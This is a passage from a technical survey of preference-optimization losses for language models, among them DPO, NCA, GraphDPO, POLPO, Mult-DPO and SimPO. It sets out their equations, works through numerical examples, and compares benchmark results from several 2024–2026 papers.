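InfoNCA is the same as DPO on ordinary preference pairs, so Chen and colleagues compared only NCA with DPO there. They trained on 220,000 pairs from UltraInteract, a dataset of reasoning problems, together with 340,000 pairs from UltraFeedback. The scores cover general reasoning (BBH), coding (LeetCode and HumanEval) and mathematics:

| Benchmark | 7B: SFT | DPO | NCA | 8×7B: SFT | DPO | NCA |
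|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBH | 60.9 | 61.7 | 60.8 | 75.6 | 74.9 | 75.6 |
| LeetCode | 3.3 | 2.2 | 3.3 | 16.7 | 17.2 | 21.1 |
| HumanEval | 28.1 | 31.7 | 26.8 | 61.0 | 47.6 | 62.8 |
| GSM-Plus | 28.5 | 12.1 | 32.3 | 57.6 | 55.8 | 61.5 |
| MATH | 5.8 | 6.4 | 11.7 | 40.1 | 35.3 | 41.6 |
| TheoremQA | 7.0 | 9.8 | 11.0 | 25.9 | 26.9 | 26.9 |
| SVAMP | 26.9 | 34.1 | 65.3 | 85.9 | 67.3 | 86.8 |
| ASDiv | 35.8 | 46.1 | 74.3 | 87.5 | 75.7 | 86.9 |
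| Average | 24.5 | 25.5 | 35.7 | 56.3 | 50.1 | 57.9 |

NCA's average was 10.2 points higher than DPO's on the smaller model and 7.8 points higher on the larger one. On the larger model, most of that gap comes from DPO scoring 6.2 points below the SFT model, while NCA scored only 1.6 points above it.

Another possible explanation for the smaller model's gain is that Chen and colleagues had not first fine-tuned it on UltraInteract's preferred solutions, as they had the larger model. NCA raises the probability of preferred responses, so it may have taught the smaller model what ordinary fine-tuning would have. Nearly three-quarters of NCA's lead over DPO on that model comes from SVAMP and ASDiv, two sets of simple arithmetic word problems. A comparison with fine-tuning alone would have shown whether this explanation is right. Both losses also used β = 0.1 throughout, which may suit NCA better.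 In separate tests on UltraFeedback, DPO sometimes collapsed at settings where NCA did not.

As the theory predicts, the log-probability of the preferred responses fell during DPO training and rose during NCA training. On rated lists, it likewise fell with InfoNCA and rose with NCA. In the outputs Chen and colleagues printed, the NCA model stayed closer to the preferred answers in the training data, in one case reproducing the answer word for word. They recommend NCA for tasks such as mathematics, where the preferred response is often a correct solution worth copying, and consider DPO better for open-ended instructions, where "preferred" may only mean better than the alternative.

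### Candidates from other models

The derivation assumes that the candidates come from the reference model, but UltraFeedback's come instead from four different language models, as *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes.

Which model wrote the responses matters little for InfoNCA's formal solution, because the loss on any list is lowest when the gaps in s match the gaps in reward divided by α. In practice, the source still determines which responses training covers, as the RSO experiments showed.

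NCA depends on the assumption more than InfoNCA does, because it also sets the level of the scores. Its estimate of Z(x) should be an average over the reference model's responses. Suppose all four responses came from stronger models and had equally high ratings. Each would have a soft label of 0.25 and an optimal score of zero, so NCA would leave their probabilities unchanged even though all four were better than anything the reference model usually writes. The absolute likelihood that NCA sets for a response therefore depends on the quality of the other candidates in the list.

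### Likelihood underdetermination

Guo, Li and Chen (2025), in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*, gave the problem a name, likelihood underdetermination, and traced it to how developers compute the DPO loss. They rewrote the loss, averaged over all pairs of responses, as two parts with the same gradient:

$$-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y}\big[u(y)\log\pi_\theta(y)\big]+\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{y_1,y_2}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\tfrac12\,\big\|\,\sigma(s_1-s_2)\big)\Big]$$

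Here u(y) is the average chance that y beats another response, minus one half. The first part, the optimizer, raises the log-probability of responses that usually win and lowers that of responses that usually lose, one response at a time. The second part, the regularizer, measures how far the model's predicted preferences are from 50/50 and doesn't depend on the preference labels.

DPO's loss on a single pair splits the same way. A leads B by 1.5, and the loss of 0.20 is the sum of −0.75, which falls as the lead grows, and 0.95, which is smallest when the two scores are equal.

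When computed over all possible responses, the regularizer is zero only if the model equals the reference model, so it constrains every probability. In practice, DPO computes it only on the labelled pairs, where it depends only on the preferred response's lead over the rejected one, so both responses can become less likely. Guo and colleagues proved that the complete regularizer prevents this. If an optimal solution exists, it gives every unlabelled or tied response the same ratio of new to old probability, with preferred responses above that ratio and rejected ones below it.

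This explains why DPO's loss permits the fall, but not why it happens so often. Other researchers attribute it to the training dynamics, for example the similarity between the two responses in a pair. Guo and colleagues suggest that ordinary forgetting causes much of it. After fine-tuning, the labelled responses are far more probable than random text, so updates that aren't aimed at preserving them tend to lower their probability. Once the preferred response's lead over the rejected one is large enough, DPO's loss no longer pushes those probabilities back up.

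Their remedy, proximalized preference optimization, is abbreviated PRO, as are the unrelated methods of Hopkins and May and of Song and colleagues. It groups all unlabelled responses into one "hyper response" H, whose probability is 1 minus the sum of the labelled responses' probabilities. The regularizer then covers the whole distribution without sampling, which Guo and colleagues say is 10 to 100 times slower than training.

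Individual responses are extremely improbable (A's probability is e^−38), so H has almost all the probability under both the trained and the reference model, and its score stays close to zero. The regularizer in effect compares each labelled response with a fixed option whose score is zero, much as NCA does.

For rated responses, u is the rating minus the average rating for the prompt. For candidates A to D it is 0.375, 0.075, −0.025 and −0.425, so the optimizer mainly raises the probability of A and lowers that of D, and gives C almost no weight. The formula also accepts good-or-bad labels. Guo and colleagues report that their method matched or beat DPO and several methods designed for a single type of feedback. It performed about as well with 100 undesired responses for every desired one as with equal numbers.

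## Ties, partial orders and noisy rankings, 2024 to 2026

Most of the losses covered so far need a strict ranking of the candidates, or ratings precise enough to produce one, but real data often provide neither. Suppose a checker marks four of eight sampled answers to a mathematics problem right and the other four wrong. This orders 16 of the 28 pairs of answers and leaves 12 tied. Using a Plackett–Luce loss then requires putting the tied answers in an arbitrary order.

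Graded labels, such as star ratings or the share of tests a program passes, leave ties between responses with the same grade. With several criteria, two responses can each be better on a different one, so neither is better overall. A complete ranking can also be wrong, because annotators disagree and reward models make mistakes, especially on near ties.

Some methods train only on the comparisons the data support, while others keep the full ranking and limit the effect of errors in it.

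### Sets of good and bad responses

In the simplest case, a prompt has several good responses and several bad ones, with no order inside either set. Multi-Preference Optimization (MPO, 2024), as *Beyond Pairs* describes it, contrasts the two sets as wholes. The simplest contrast of this kind extends Bradley–Terry from two responses to two sets, G (good) and H (bad):

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{set}}=-\log\frac{\sum_{i\in G}e^{s_i}}{\sum_{j\in G\cup H}e^{s_j}}$$

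The fraction is the Plackett–Luce probability that the first choice comes from the good set, so one high-scoring good response is enough to make the loss small. If A and B are good and C and D are bad, the loss is 0.59. Training raises A's score with a gradient of magnitude 0.36 and B's with only 0.08, although B has the lowest score of the four.

A stricter aim is for every good response to beat every bad one. Zhu, Steck and colleagues (2026), in *Mult-DPO*, studied this aim for recommender systems, where a user's history shows many liked items but no order among them. They added up the Plackett–Luce probabilities of all rankings that put the good set on top, which gives the marginalised likelihood

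$$P(G\succ H)=\sum_{\rho}\prod_{t=1}^{k}\frac{e^{s_{\rho(t)}}}{b+\sum_{j=t}^{k}e^{s_{\rho(j)}}},\qquad b=\sum_{i\in H}e^{s_i}$$

The outer sum runs over every order ρ of the k good responses. The order of the bad responses has no effect, because the loss depends only on their total b. When A and B are good and C and D are bad, there are two orders, with probabilities 0.085 and 0.051. They sum to 0.136, which gives a loss of 1.99. Training now raises B with strength 0.78 and A with 0.35, so the weaker good response is pushed up more.

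Ten good items have 3.6 million orders. An equivalent formula cuts this to about a thousand terms, but the number still doubles with each added item. Zhu and colleagues therefore replaced the ranking with a simpler event. Draw k times, with replacement, from a softmax over all the candidates, and ask for the probability that each good one comes up exactly once:

$$P_{\mathrm{MN}}=k!\prod_{i\in G}\frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}},\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{Mult}}=-\sum_{i\in G}s_i+k\log\sum_j e^{s_j}-\log k!$$

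For A and B, this multinomial probability is 2 × 0.46 × 0.10 = 0.092, so the loss is 2.38. Zhu and colleagues proved that the multinomial loss is never below the exact loss and exceeds it by at most (k − 1) log(1 + a/b), where a and b are the totals of e^s over the good set and the negatives. In the example, the gap is 0.39 and the bound is 0.81. Harder negatives increase b, which lowers the bound.

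As a side effect, the multinomial loss pulls the good responses towards equal scores, because a product of shares is largest when the shares are equal. In the example, it raises A's score with a strength of only 0.09 because A already has nearly half the total, and it would lower the score if A had more than half. Under the exact likelihood, raising a good response's score always reduces the loss.

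Zhu and colleagues tested Mult-DPO on book recommendations (Goodreads), film ratings (MovieLens) and requests for recommendations on Reddit. The table gives NDCG for the top five recommendations of a Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion parameters:

| Training | Goodreads | MovieLens | Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning (BigRec) | 0.111 | 0.075 | 0.123 |
| DPO, one pair | 0.087 | 0.056 | 0.092 |
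| First Plackett–Luce stage, one good item against several bad | 0.118 | 0.063 | 0.104 |
| DPO, all good–bad pairs | 0.125 | 0.067 | 0.115 |
| Mult-DPO | 0.129 | 0.075 | 0.137 |

Standard errors are 0.002 to 0.0035, so Mult-DPO's lead over all-pairs DPO is clear on Reddit, likely on MovieLens and uncertain on Goodreads. Mult-DPO did no better than supervised fine-tuning on MovieLens, and one-pair DPO did worse than fine-tuning on all three datasets. Zhu and colleagues could not compare the finished models with ones trained on the exact likelihood, because that likelihood was practical only for prompts with at most three good items, a small part of the data.

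The version for graded labels applies the same loss at each boundary between grades. On MovieLens, using four grades instead of a good–bad split raised a 0.5B model's NDCG from 0.065 to 0.073.

When only one response is good, the exact and multinomial losses coincide, and both equal the first stage of the Plackett–Luce loss. *STAIF* (Hong, Cheng et al., 2026) used this form to train models to follow instructions with many requirements. Each prompt had one response that met every requirement and three unranked rejected responses, made by dropping half of the subjective requirements, dropping all of them, or reversing their meaning. With one rejected response, the loss is DPO. Using three instead raised the share of IFEval prompts on which the model met every checkable requirement from 76.3% to 79.4% for Qwen2.5-7B, and from 76.5% to 80.1% for Tulu3-8B. On IFBench, a harder test, the gains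 were 4.4 and 3.4 percentage points. Each figure comes from a single run, and the added responses also introduced new kinds of mistake, which may explain part of the gain.

### Partial orders

Sets and grades are special cases of a partial order, in which some pairs have a known winner and others do not. GraphDPO, the method in *Beyond Pairs*, draws the known comparisons as arrows from better responses to worse ones. Each response then competes only with those it beats:

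$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{graph}}=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i}\ell_i,\qquad \ell_i=-\log\frac{e^{s_i}}{e^{s_i}+\sum_{j:\,y_i\succ y_j}e^{s_j}}$$

The sum covers the m responses that beat at least one other. If B and C are tied, the terms are 0.79 for A against all the others, 0.97 for B against D and 0.47 for C against D, which average 0.75. The tie keeps B and C out of each other's terms, whereas a strict order with B above C would add C to B's term and raise that term to 1.68.

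POLPO (partial-order likelihood policy optimization), from *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings*, uses the probability that all the known comparisons hold at once. It adds up the Plackett–Luce probabilities of every full ranking σ that agrees with the set R of known comparisons:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{POLPO}}=-\log\sum_{\sigma\ \text{consistent with}\ R}P_{\mathrm{PL}}(\sigma)$$

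With B and C tied, two rankings put A first and D last. A, B, C, D has probability 0.053 and A, C, B, D has probability 0.087. They sum to 0.140, which gives a loss of 1.97, compared with 2.94 for the forced order A, B, C, D. Treating B and C as tied also reduces the magnitude of the gradient that lowers C's score from 0.41 to 0.02, and most of the downward gradient then goes to D.

GraphDPO's three terms add up to 2.24, more than POLPO's 1.97, because GraphDPO in effect treats "B beats D" and "C beats D" as independent events. Under Plackett–Luce they are related, since a low-scoring D makes both more likely. The product of their probabilities is 0.235, but the probability that both hold is 0.307. POLPO sums over more terms, but this takes little compute for small groups. Eight responses have 40,320 full rankings but only 256 subsets, and an algorithm that works through the subsets gives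 the exact value. In the coding experiments, this computation added less than 0.1% to training time.

POLPO was designed for tasks with several automatic checks. Suppose three programs face three tests. The first passes tests 1 and 2, the second passes only test 3, and the third passes only test 1. The first program is better than the third, because it passes everything the third passes and one test more. This relation is called Pareto dominance. The second program passes a test that both others fail, so it is neither better nor worse than they are. Three full rankings agree with this, and their probabilities add up to

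$$\frac{e^{s_1}}{e^{s_1}+e^{s_3}}$$

which is the Bradley–Terry probability that the first program beats the third. The second program's score cancels, and the loss is DPO on the one known pair. Scoring by the number of tests passed would instead put the first program above the second.

### Results for GraphDPO and POLPO

*Beyond Pairs* reports experiments with Qwen3 models of 4 billion parameters on school mathematics (GSM8K), competition mathematics (MATH-500) and programming problems (APPS). Every preference method trained on eight fresh samples per prompt. The figures are accuracies in per cent:

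| Method | GSM8K | MATH-500 | APPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 85.6 | 84.0 | 68.7 |
| DPO, best against worst of eight | 87.1 | 82.7 | 68.4 |
| Plackett–Luce, ties in arbitrary order | 88.8 | 82.3 | 68.8 |
| LiPO-λ | 89.7 | 85.4 | 69.0 |
| MPO | 90.0 | 84.5 | 67.7 |
| GraphDPO | 92.4 | 87.4 | 72.9 |

The GraphDPO results table lists the Plackett–Luce baseline as PRO, but that baseline uses DPO's score s and differs from GraphDPO mainly in how it treats ties. On the two mathematics sets an answer is either right or wrong, so the 3.6- and 5.1-point gains over Plackett–Luce come almost entirely from leaving out comparisons between equally good answers. On APPS, GraphDPO grouped programs by the share of tests they passed, but only 18% of prompts produced three or more distinct levels among eight samples from the untrained model, so real data of this kind are mostly ties.

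On GSM8K, adding a verified solution as an extra top-ranked response raised GraphDPO's accuracy by 3.0 points with two samples per prompt and by 0.3 points with eight. Without the verified solution, GraphDPO with two samples is ordinary DPO with a KL penalty. That version scored 88.8%, at least as high as DPO trained on the best and worst of eight samples. With four samples, GraphDPO scored 92.0%.

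POLPO's experiments also trained on eight fresh samples per prompt. They compared GRPO with two rewards, one for passing every check and one equal to the share of checks passed, and three losses trained on the same dominance relations. The columns cover short Python problems (MBPP), the easier APPS problems and IFM5, a set of instructions with one to five checkable requirements. Figures are the percentage of prompts on which the model passed every check:

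| Method | MBPP, 0.6B model | MBPP, 4B | APPS, 1.5B | IFM5, 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, all-or-nothing reward | 41.5 | 66.5 | 23.6 | 56.4 |
| GRPO, share of checks passed | 42.5 | 66.6 | 23.3 | 57.1 |
| DPO on every dominance pair | 39.7 | 66.3 | 21.7 | 61.0 |
| GraphDPO | 41.3 | 65.9 | 21.8 | 59.6 |
| POLPO | 44.7 | 67.9 | 25.9 | 61.3 |

POLPO led in every column. It beat pairwise DPO by 5.0 points for the smallest model but by only 0.3 on IFM5, which is within the variation between training runs. The APPS column comes from one run per method. GraphDPO did no better than GRPO on any of the three coding tests, although it led GRPO by 4 points on APPS in its own paper. The two studies used different models and different rules for building the graph, so their results do not directly contradict each other, but GraphDPO's coding advantage has not carried over to a second set-up.

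Pareto dominance can also provide no training signal. If each of eight programs passes a test that the other seven fail, no program dominates another and the loss is zero. This becomes more likely as the number of checks grows.

### Choosing from a list

People who see several responses often pick one favourite, or their top two or three, and leave the rest unranked. Economists and marketing researchers have long modelled such choices, for example which product a shopper takes from a shelf. *Beyond Pairwise* (Tang and Feng, 2025) applies that work to language models with ranked choice preference optimization (RCPO), which treats the prompt as the situation and the candidate responses as the options. Any model that predicts a choice from the options' rewards can become a training loss when the trainer substitutes s for the reward and maximises the likelihood of the observed choices.

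Under the multinomial logit model, the standard one in economics, the loss for a single favourite is the first stage of the Plackett–Luce loss, and the loss for a top-k list is the sum of the first k stages. If a person picks A and then B, the loss is 0.79 + 1.68 = 2.47, and C and D stay unordered.

Tang and Feng also used a less familiar model, Mallows-RMJ. It assumes a central ranking of the options, and a person's ranking becomes less likely the further it lies from the central one. For a single favourite w, their loss is

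$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\phi(x)\sum_{i\ne w}\sigma(s_i-s_w)$$

The sum is a smooth count of the candidates that the language model scores above the favourite. If A is the favourite, the sum is 0.18 + 0.38 + 0.27, or 0.83, out of a maximum of 3. The parameter φ lies between 0 and 1 and describes how much people's rankings vary for that prompt. The factor −log φ gives more weight to prompts on which people agree more.

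This loss has a much smaller gradient than DPO on large errors. If the favourite trails another candidate by 5, DPO's gradient on the pair is 0.99, close to its maximum. The gradient of σ is only 0.007, and it is largest when the two scores are equal. A label that strongly conflicts with the model's scores therefore has little effect on training, whether the label is wrong or correct.

Tang and Feng report that RCPO consistently beat competitive baselines on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Gemma-2-9B-it and Mistral-7B-Instruct, and that its Mallows version did well with both pairs and ranked choices. Haldar and colleagues later tested the Mallows version against the Plackett–Luce loss while evaluating their own method.

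### Losses from other divergences

Haldar and colleagues started from a different view of preference training. They treat the higher-ranked responses as samples from one distribution and the lower-ranked ones as samples from another, and they train the score s to tell the two apart. An f-divergence is a measure of how far apart two distributions are, and KL divergence is one example. Each f-divergence leads to a different loss, and the family is called f-RPO. For reverse KL, the KL divergence with the two distributions swapped, the loss is

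$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{RKL}}=\sum_{i=1}^{K}\left(a_i\,e^{-s_i}+b_i\,s_i\right)$$

Here a_i is the weight of rank i as the better response in a comparison, and b_i is its weight as the worse one. With four candidates, ordered from best to worst, a is 0.50, 0.33, 0.17 and 0, and b is 0, 0.08, 0.28 and 0.64. These weights emphasise comparisons between distant ranks.

Each term contains a single score, so the loss fixes the level of the scores as well as their differences, as NCA does. B's term is lowest at s = log(0.33/0.08), or 1.39, and C's at −0.51. A's term keeps falling as its score rises, and D's as its score drops. On this list, training raises A and B and lowers C and D. Haldar and colleagues proved that, with weights of this kind and an ideal fit, the scores follow the true order of quality.

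They built rankings of five by collecting answers to UltraFeedback prompts from five models of different ability and scoring them with a reward model. They kept only lists whose neighbouring scores were well separated. All the trained models started from base models without instruction tuning. The table shows how often GPT-4.1 mini preferred the trained model to its base model on AlpacaEval, in per cent:

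| Loss | Qwen 1.5B | Gemma 2B | Llama 3B | Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plackett–Luce on s | 56.5 | 51.3 | 68.9 | 48.6 |
| Mallows-RMJ | 58.8 | 61.7 | 83.2 | 50.8 |
| f-RPO, reverse KL | 70.1 | 69.1 | 88.3 | 51.2 |
| f-RPO, total variation | 81.2 | 65.8 | 94.8 | 55.3 |

The Mallows loss beat Plackett–Luce on all four models, by 2 to 14 points, and both f-RPO losses beat the Mallows loss. The gaps were small on the 8B model, which Plackett–Luce did not improve over its base. The data set excluded near ties, so these results don't show how the losses handle noise.

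Most of the f-RPO family lacked this advantage. In the rank-correlation test on the 0.5B Qwen model, the four divergences other than reverse KL and total variation scored between 0.093 and 0.105, no better than the Plackett–Luce loss at 0.113. The choice of divergence mattered more than the general framework. The theory guarantees the right order for every member of the family, so it does not predict which ones work.

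### Rankings that contain errors

Where a complete ranking exists but may be wrong, the trainer can prepare for the worst case. Wu and colleagues assume that the recorded ranking σ* is right with probability at least 1 − ρ, and that an adversary chooses the ranking in the remaining cases. The resulting loss mixes two Plackett–Luce losses:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{robust}}=(1-\rho)\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{PL}}(\sigma^*)+\rho\,\max_{\sigma}\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{PL}}(\sigma)$$

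The maximum covers all K! rankings, but Wu and colleagues proved that the ranking with the highest loss always lists the candidates from lowest score to highest, so one sort finds it. For A to D that order is B, D, C, A, with a loss of 4.94, compared with 2.94 for the recorded order. With ρ = 0.05 the robust loss is 3.04.

The worst-case term is small when the scores are close and grows with the gaps between them, so it limits how confident the model becomes. With two candidates and ρ = 0.05, the loss is lowest when the better response's score leads by 2.94, which corresponds to a 95% chance of being preferred. DPO's loss would keep falling as the lead grew.

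The next table adds the robust loss, with ρ = 0.05, to the tests that Wu and colleagues ran with corrupted UltraFeedback rankings. The figures are Kendall's τ on clean test rankings:

| Training rankings | 0.6B: Plackett–Luce | Robust | 8B: Plackett–Luce | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.288 | 0.276 | 0.362 | 0.347 |
| Closest neighbours swapped, 40% of lists | 0.268 | 0.274 | 0.348 | 0.356 |
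| Closest neighbours swapped, all lists | 0.244 | 0.262 | 0.322 | 0.327 |
| Wrong response first, 40% of lists | 0.243 | 0.251 | 0.321 | 0.329 |
| Wrong response first, all lists | 0.119 | 0.154 | 0.103 | 0.146 |

The robust loss was better in all eight noisy cases and slightly worse in both clean ones. Most of the gains are under 0.02, and the table has no error bars. The larger gains appear only when every list has a wrong response on top, and no method ranked well there. Two existing robust versions of DPO scored below ordinary DPO in that case. The robust loss is also sensitive to ρ, and with ρ = 0.10 it did worse than plain Plackett–Luce in seven of the eight noisy cases.

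The pattern was similar in Wu and colleagues' online experiments. With GPT-4 as the judge, the robust loss raised the 8B model's win rate against the dataset's preferred responses from 23.8% to 28.9% with lists of four, and from 25.0% to 27.7% with lists of two. The percentages fit a test of about 256 prompts, so the larger gain would be about 13 prompts. The robust loss helped more than the extra candidates did, but either effect could be partly due to chance.

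### Order instead of reward size in online training

GRPO samples a group of answers to each prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the standard deviation. The size of the rewards therefore affects the update. POLPO and some other recent methods also train on groups of answers but use only the order of the answers within each group.

The clearest benefit is learning from partial success. If no answer in a group passes every check, an all-or-nothing reward is zero for all of them and GRPO learns nothing from the group. In a controlled POLPO experiment on this problem, a small model assembled programs that label multiples of two numbers, and the programs were tested on 60 inputs. In all 15 runs, POLPO reached a 90% chance of writing a fully correct program after about 100,000 sampled programs. GRPO with the all-or-nothing reward never reached 90%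 in 512,000 samples.

GRPO rewarded with the share of tests passed succeeded in seven of the 15 runs. When the two numbers were 3 and 11, only the input 33 was a multiple of both. After about 150,000 programs, the GRPO model passed 98% of tests on average but had a 0.03% chance of getting 33 right, because one test in 60 hardly changes the average. Under Pareto dominance, a program that also gets 33 right beats an otherwise identical one outright, and POLPO's chance of getting 33 right was 99%.

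On MBPP, POLPO's ordering and loss worked better together than either did alone. Full POLPO scored 44.7% with the 0.6B model and 67.9% with the 4B model. Keeping POLPO's loss but ranking programs by the share of tests passed gave 42.0% and 67.4%. Putting weights derived from the dominance relation into GRPO's update gave 40.5% and 66.2%, no better than ordinary GRPO.

de Vries, Lawrence and Dai (2026), in *Follow the Winners*, used order to avoid groups altogether. Their method, FTW, adapts the cross-entropy method, an optimisation technique from the 1990s that samples many solutions, keeps the best and refits the sampler to them. FTW stores recent attempts in a buffer, draws small batches of C from it, keeps the top K of each batch and trains the model to make those winners more likely, with a KL penalty. With K = 1 this is close to RAFT's imitation of the best sample.

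GRPO needs several attempts from the same starting point, which is hard to arrange for an agent working on a live system. FTW does not need this, so a batch can contain attempts at different tasks, and an attempt may win partly because its task was easy.

On Search-R1, a question-answering test with a search tool, a 3B Qwen2.5 model trained with FTW answered 35.5% of questions correctly, compared with published figures of 32.5% for PPO and 33.6% for GRPO. De Vries and colleagues claim only that FTW matches PPO and GRPO, since another group ran those experiments. On the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, FTW learned about as fast as PPO and GRPO when it kept one or two winners out of five.

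Using only the order of rewards also makes training less sensitive to extreme values. In small decision problems with heavy-tailed rewards, GRPO became unstable, while DPO and FTW remained stable. However, order-based training may not favour the option with the highest average reward. Suppose one strategy always earns 1, and another earns 10 a fifth of the time and otherwise nothing. GRPO favours the second because its average is higher, but DPO favours the first, which wins 80% of head-to-head comparisons. Which one FTW favours depends on its settings. If the buffer holds equal numbers of both and FTW keeps one winner from each batch of 16, about 81% of batches contain a 10, so FTW favours the risky strategy. De Vries and colleagues derive this dependence on K and C for normally distributed rewards.

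Ties caused the one clear failure. When FTW kept three winners out of five on Sokoban, its success rate peaked at about 40% and then collapsed. A Sokoban attempt either succeeds or fails, so when a batch had fewer than three successes, FTW also kept failures as winners, and the model learned to imitate them.

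## Later tests against pairwise DPO

Most of the results so far come from researchers testing a loss they proposed themselves, which gave them more reason to tune it than its competitors. When a ranking loss is only a baseline in someone else's paper, the bias is reversed. A good result is then stronger evidence for the loss, and a bad one may partly reflect insufficient tuning.

### RRHF and SLiC-HF as baselines

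Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, ran the comparison that later papers reuse most. SimPO, their own method, applies a logistic loss with a margin γ to RRHF's score p, the log-probability per token:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SimPO}}=-\log\sigma\big(\beta(p_w-p_l)-\gamma\big)$$

"SimPO: Simple Preference Optimization with a Reference-Free Reward" compares SimPO with eight other methods, including RRHF, on Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, with two set-ups for each model. The base set-up fine-tunes the plain model and then trains it on pairs from UltraFeedback. The instruct set-up starts from the released instruction-tuned model, samples five responses per prompt, and pairs the best with the worst according to the reward model PairRM. Every method trained on one pair per prompt, so the experiment tests RRHF's loss but not its use of longer lists.

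The table gives length-controlled win rates (%) on AlpacaEval 2, with GPT-4 Turbo as both opponent and judge. The last row uses preference pairs chosen with ArmoRM, a stronger reward model.

| Set-up | Before | RRHF | SLiC-HF | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, base | 8.4 | 11.6 | 10.9 | 15.1 | 21.5 |
| Mistral-7B, instruct | 17.1 | 25.3 | 24.1 | 26.8 | 32.1 |
| Llama-3-8B, base | 6.2 | 12.1 | 12.3 | 18.2 | 22.0 |
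| Llama-3-8B, instruct | 26.0 | 31.3 | 26.9 | 40.3 | 44.7 |
| Llama-3-8B, instruct, new labels | 26.0 | 37.9 | 33.9 | 48.2 | 53.7 |

DPO beat both ranking losses in every row. On Mistral instruct its lead is small, given that each score has a standard deviation of about 1.3 points, and DPO scored lower on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult technical prompts, with 16.3% against 18.1% for RRHF and 18.9% for SLiC-HF. On Llama-3 the gaps are 6 to 14 points. Meng and colleagues concluded that better labels make the differences between algorithms smaller, but DPO's lead over RRHF grew from 9.0 to 10.3 points with the new labels.

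The Llama-3 base row probably contains an error. A more detailed table in the same paper gives RRHF 10.8 and SLiC-HF 12.1, and lists the 12.3 as the score for CPO, a logistic version of SLiC-HF. DPO leads by about 6 points or more either way.

Meng and colleagues searched more settings for RRHF and SLiC-HF than for DPO, so poor tuning probably doesn't explain DPO's lead over them. They tried four learning rates for every method, along with four weights for RRHF's likelihood term, 16 combinations of weight and margin for SLiC-HF, and three values of β for DPO. SimPO's lead is more open to doubt. On the relabelled data they set its β to 10 and γ to 3, far outside the ranges they had listed, and they describe no similar change for the baselines.

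### The likelihood term and mathematics

The ranking losses did better on mathematics. These are accuracies on GSM8K, in per cent, for the models in the first four rows above:

| Set-up | Before | RRHF | SLiC-HF | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, base | 28.1 | 4.8 | 33.7 | 21.8 |
| Mistral-7B, instruct | 40.5 | 37.8 | 39.7 | 40.3 |
| Llama-3-8B, base | 46.3 | 44.3 | 48.8 | 38.7 |
| Llama-3-8B, instruct | 68.7 | 66.1 | 66.6 | 49.8 |

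SLiC-HF maintained or improved the model's math score in three set-ups and lowered it by two points in the fourth, while DPO lowered it by 19 points on Llama-3 instruct. RRHF, however, caused the score to collapse on Mistral base.

The likelihood term is probably the reason, because it trains the model to reproduce the preferred response. When Meng and colleagues added such a term to SimPO on the relabelled data, GSM8K rose from 55.7% to 64.1% and AlpacaEval 2 fell from 53.7% to 41.4%. The term may therefore cause much of the ranking losses' deficit on open-ended prompts. Their ablations suggest that RRHF's score is not the cause. SimPO with γ = 0, which is a logistic loss on that score with no likelihood term, reached 16.8% and 30.9% on the two Mistral set-ups, ahead of DPO. Without length normalisation, SimPO scored 11.9% and 19.1%, behind DPO.

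Liu and colleagues, who were not proposing a method of their own, found a similar division in their survey of DPO methods. They followed the SimPO set-up and averaged scores on six tests of instruction-following, reasoning, mathematics and knowledge. SLiC-HF beat DPO on both base models, 27.5 to 26.8 on Mistral and 35.1 to 33.9 on Llama-3. It lost on both instruct models, 33.6 to 34.2 on Mistral and 37.4 to 38.2 on Llama-3. RRHF trailed DPO in three of the four set-ups, and on Mistral base and both Llama-3 models it scored about the same as the model before preference training.

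### Retrained, copied and re-judged baselines

In October 2026, Qu, Han and colleagues trained SLiC-HF and DPO again in *LSC-DPO*. On Llama-3-8B, SLiC-HF had a length-controlled win rate of 10.1%, compared with 19.2% for DPO and 22.7% for their own method, which adjusts DPO's β during training. On Qwen3-8B, a newer model, the rates were 12.5%, 17.2% and 22.1%. They used a single learning rate for every method, although Meng and colleagues had found that the best rate differs between methods. For their own method, they list eight target values and three starting thresholds, chosen with the help of separate development data. The results may therefore somewhat overstate SLiC-HF's deficit.

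Other papers copy the 2024 scores. *Intrinsic Mutual Information as a Modulator for Preference Optimization* (2026) reprints the SLiC-HF row, including the doubtful Llama-3 base entry. *Uniform Information Density-Based Preference Optimization* (2026) reprints the relabelled results and adds a new run of SimPO, which scored 51.9% instead of 53.7%. Reprinted scores add no new evidence about ranking losses. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026) uses only baselines without length normalisation, for fairness to its own method, so it tests SLiC-HF but not RRHF.

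Scores can change a great deal when the same trained models are evaluated again. Meng and colleagues reported 12.3% on AlpacaEval 2 for their Llama-3 base version of SLiC-HF and released the model. *ConfPO* (2025) reports 21.4% for the released model, while *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (Pang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports 5.2% for it and 9.4% for the DPO model. Scores are therefore comparable only within one evaluation, where DPO still leads SLiC-HF.

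Qu and colleagues also re-judged the released Llama-3 base models on Arena-Hard with GPT-4.1, because OpenAI had retired the original judge. The fine-tuned model without preference training now came first with 26.4%. DPO scored 16.3%, and SLiC-HF came last with 7.7%. Qu and colleagues attribute the reversal to the change of judge. But DPO had scored 15.9% under the old judge, and most other methods moved by less than 5 points, while the fine-tuned model rose from 3.3%. A different version of that model or a different prompt format might explain the reversal better.

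Guo and colleagues independently tested NCA, the noise-contrastive loss, on Mistral-7B with UltraFeedback, searching the same range of β for each method. DPO beat NCA on AlpacaEval 2 but lost to it on MT-Bench.

### Whether preference training corrects the order

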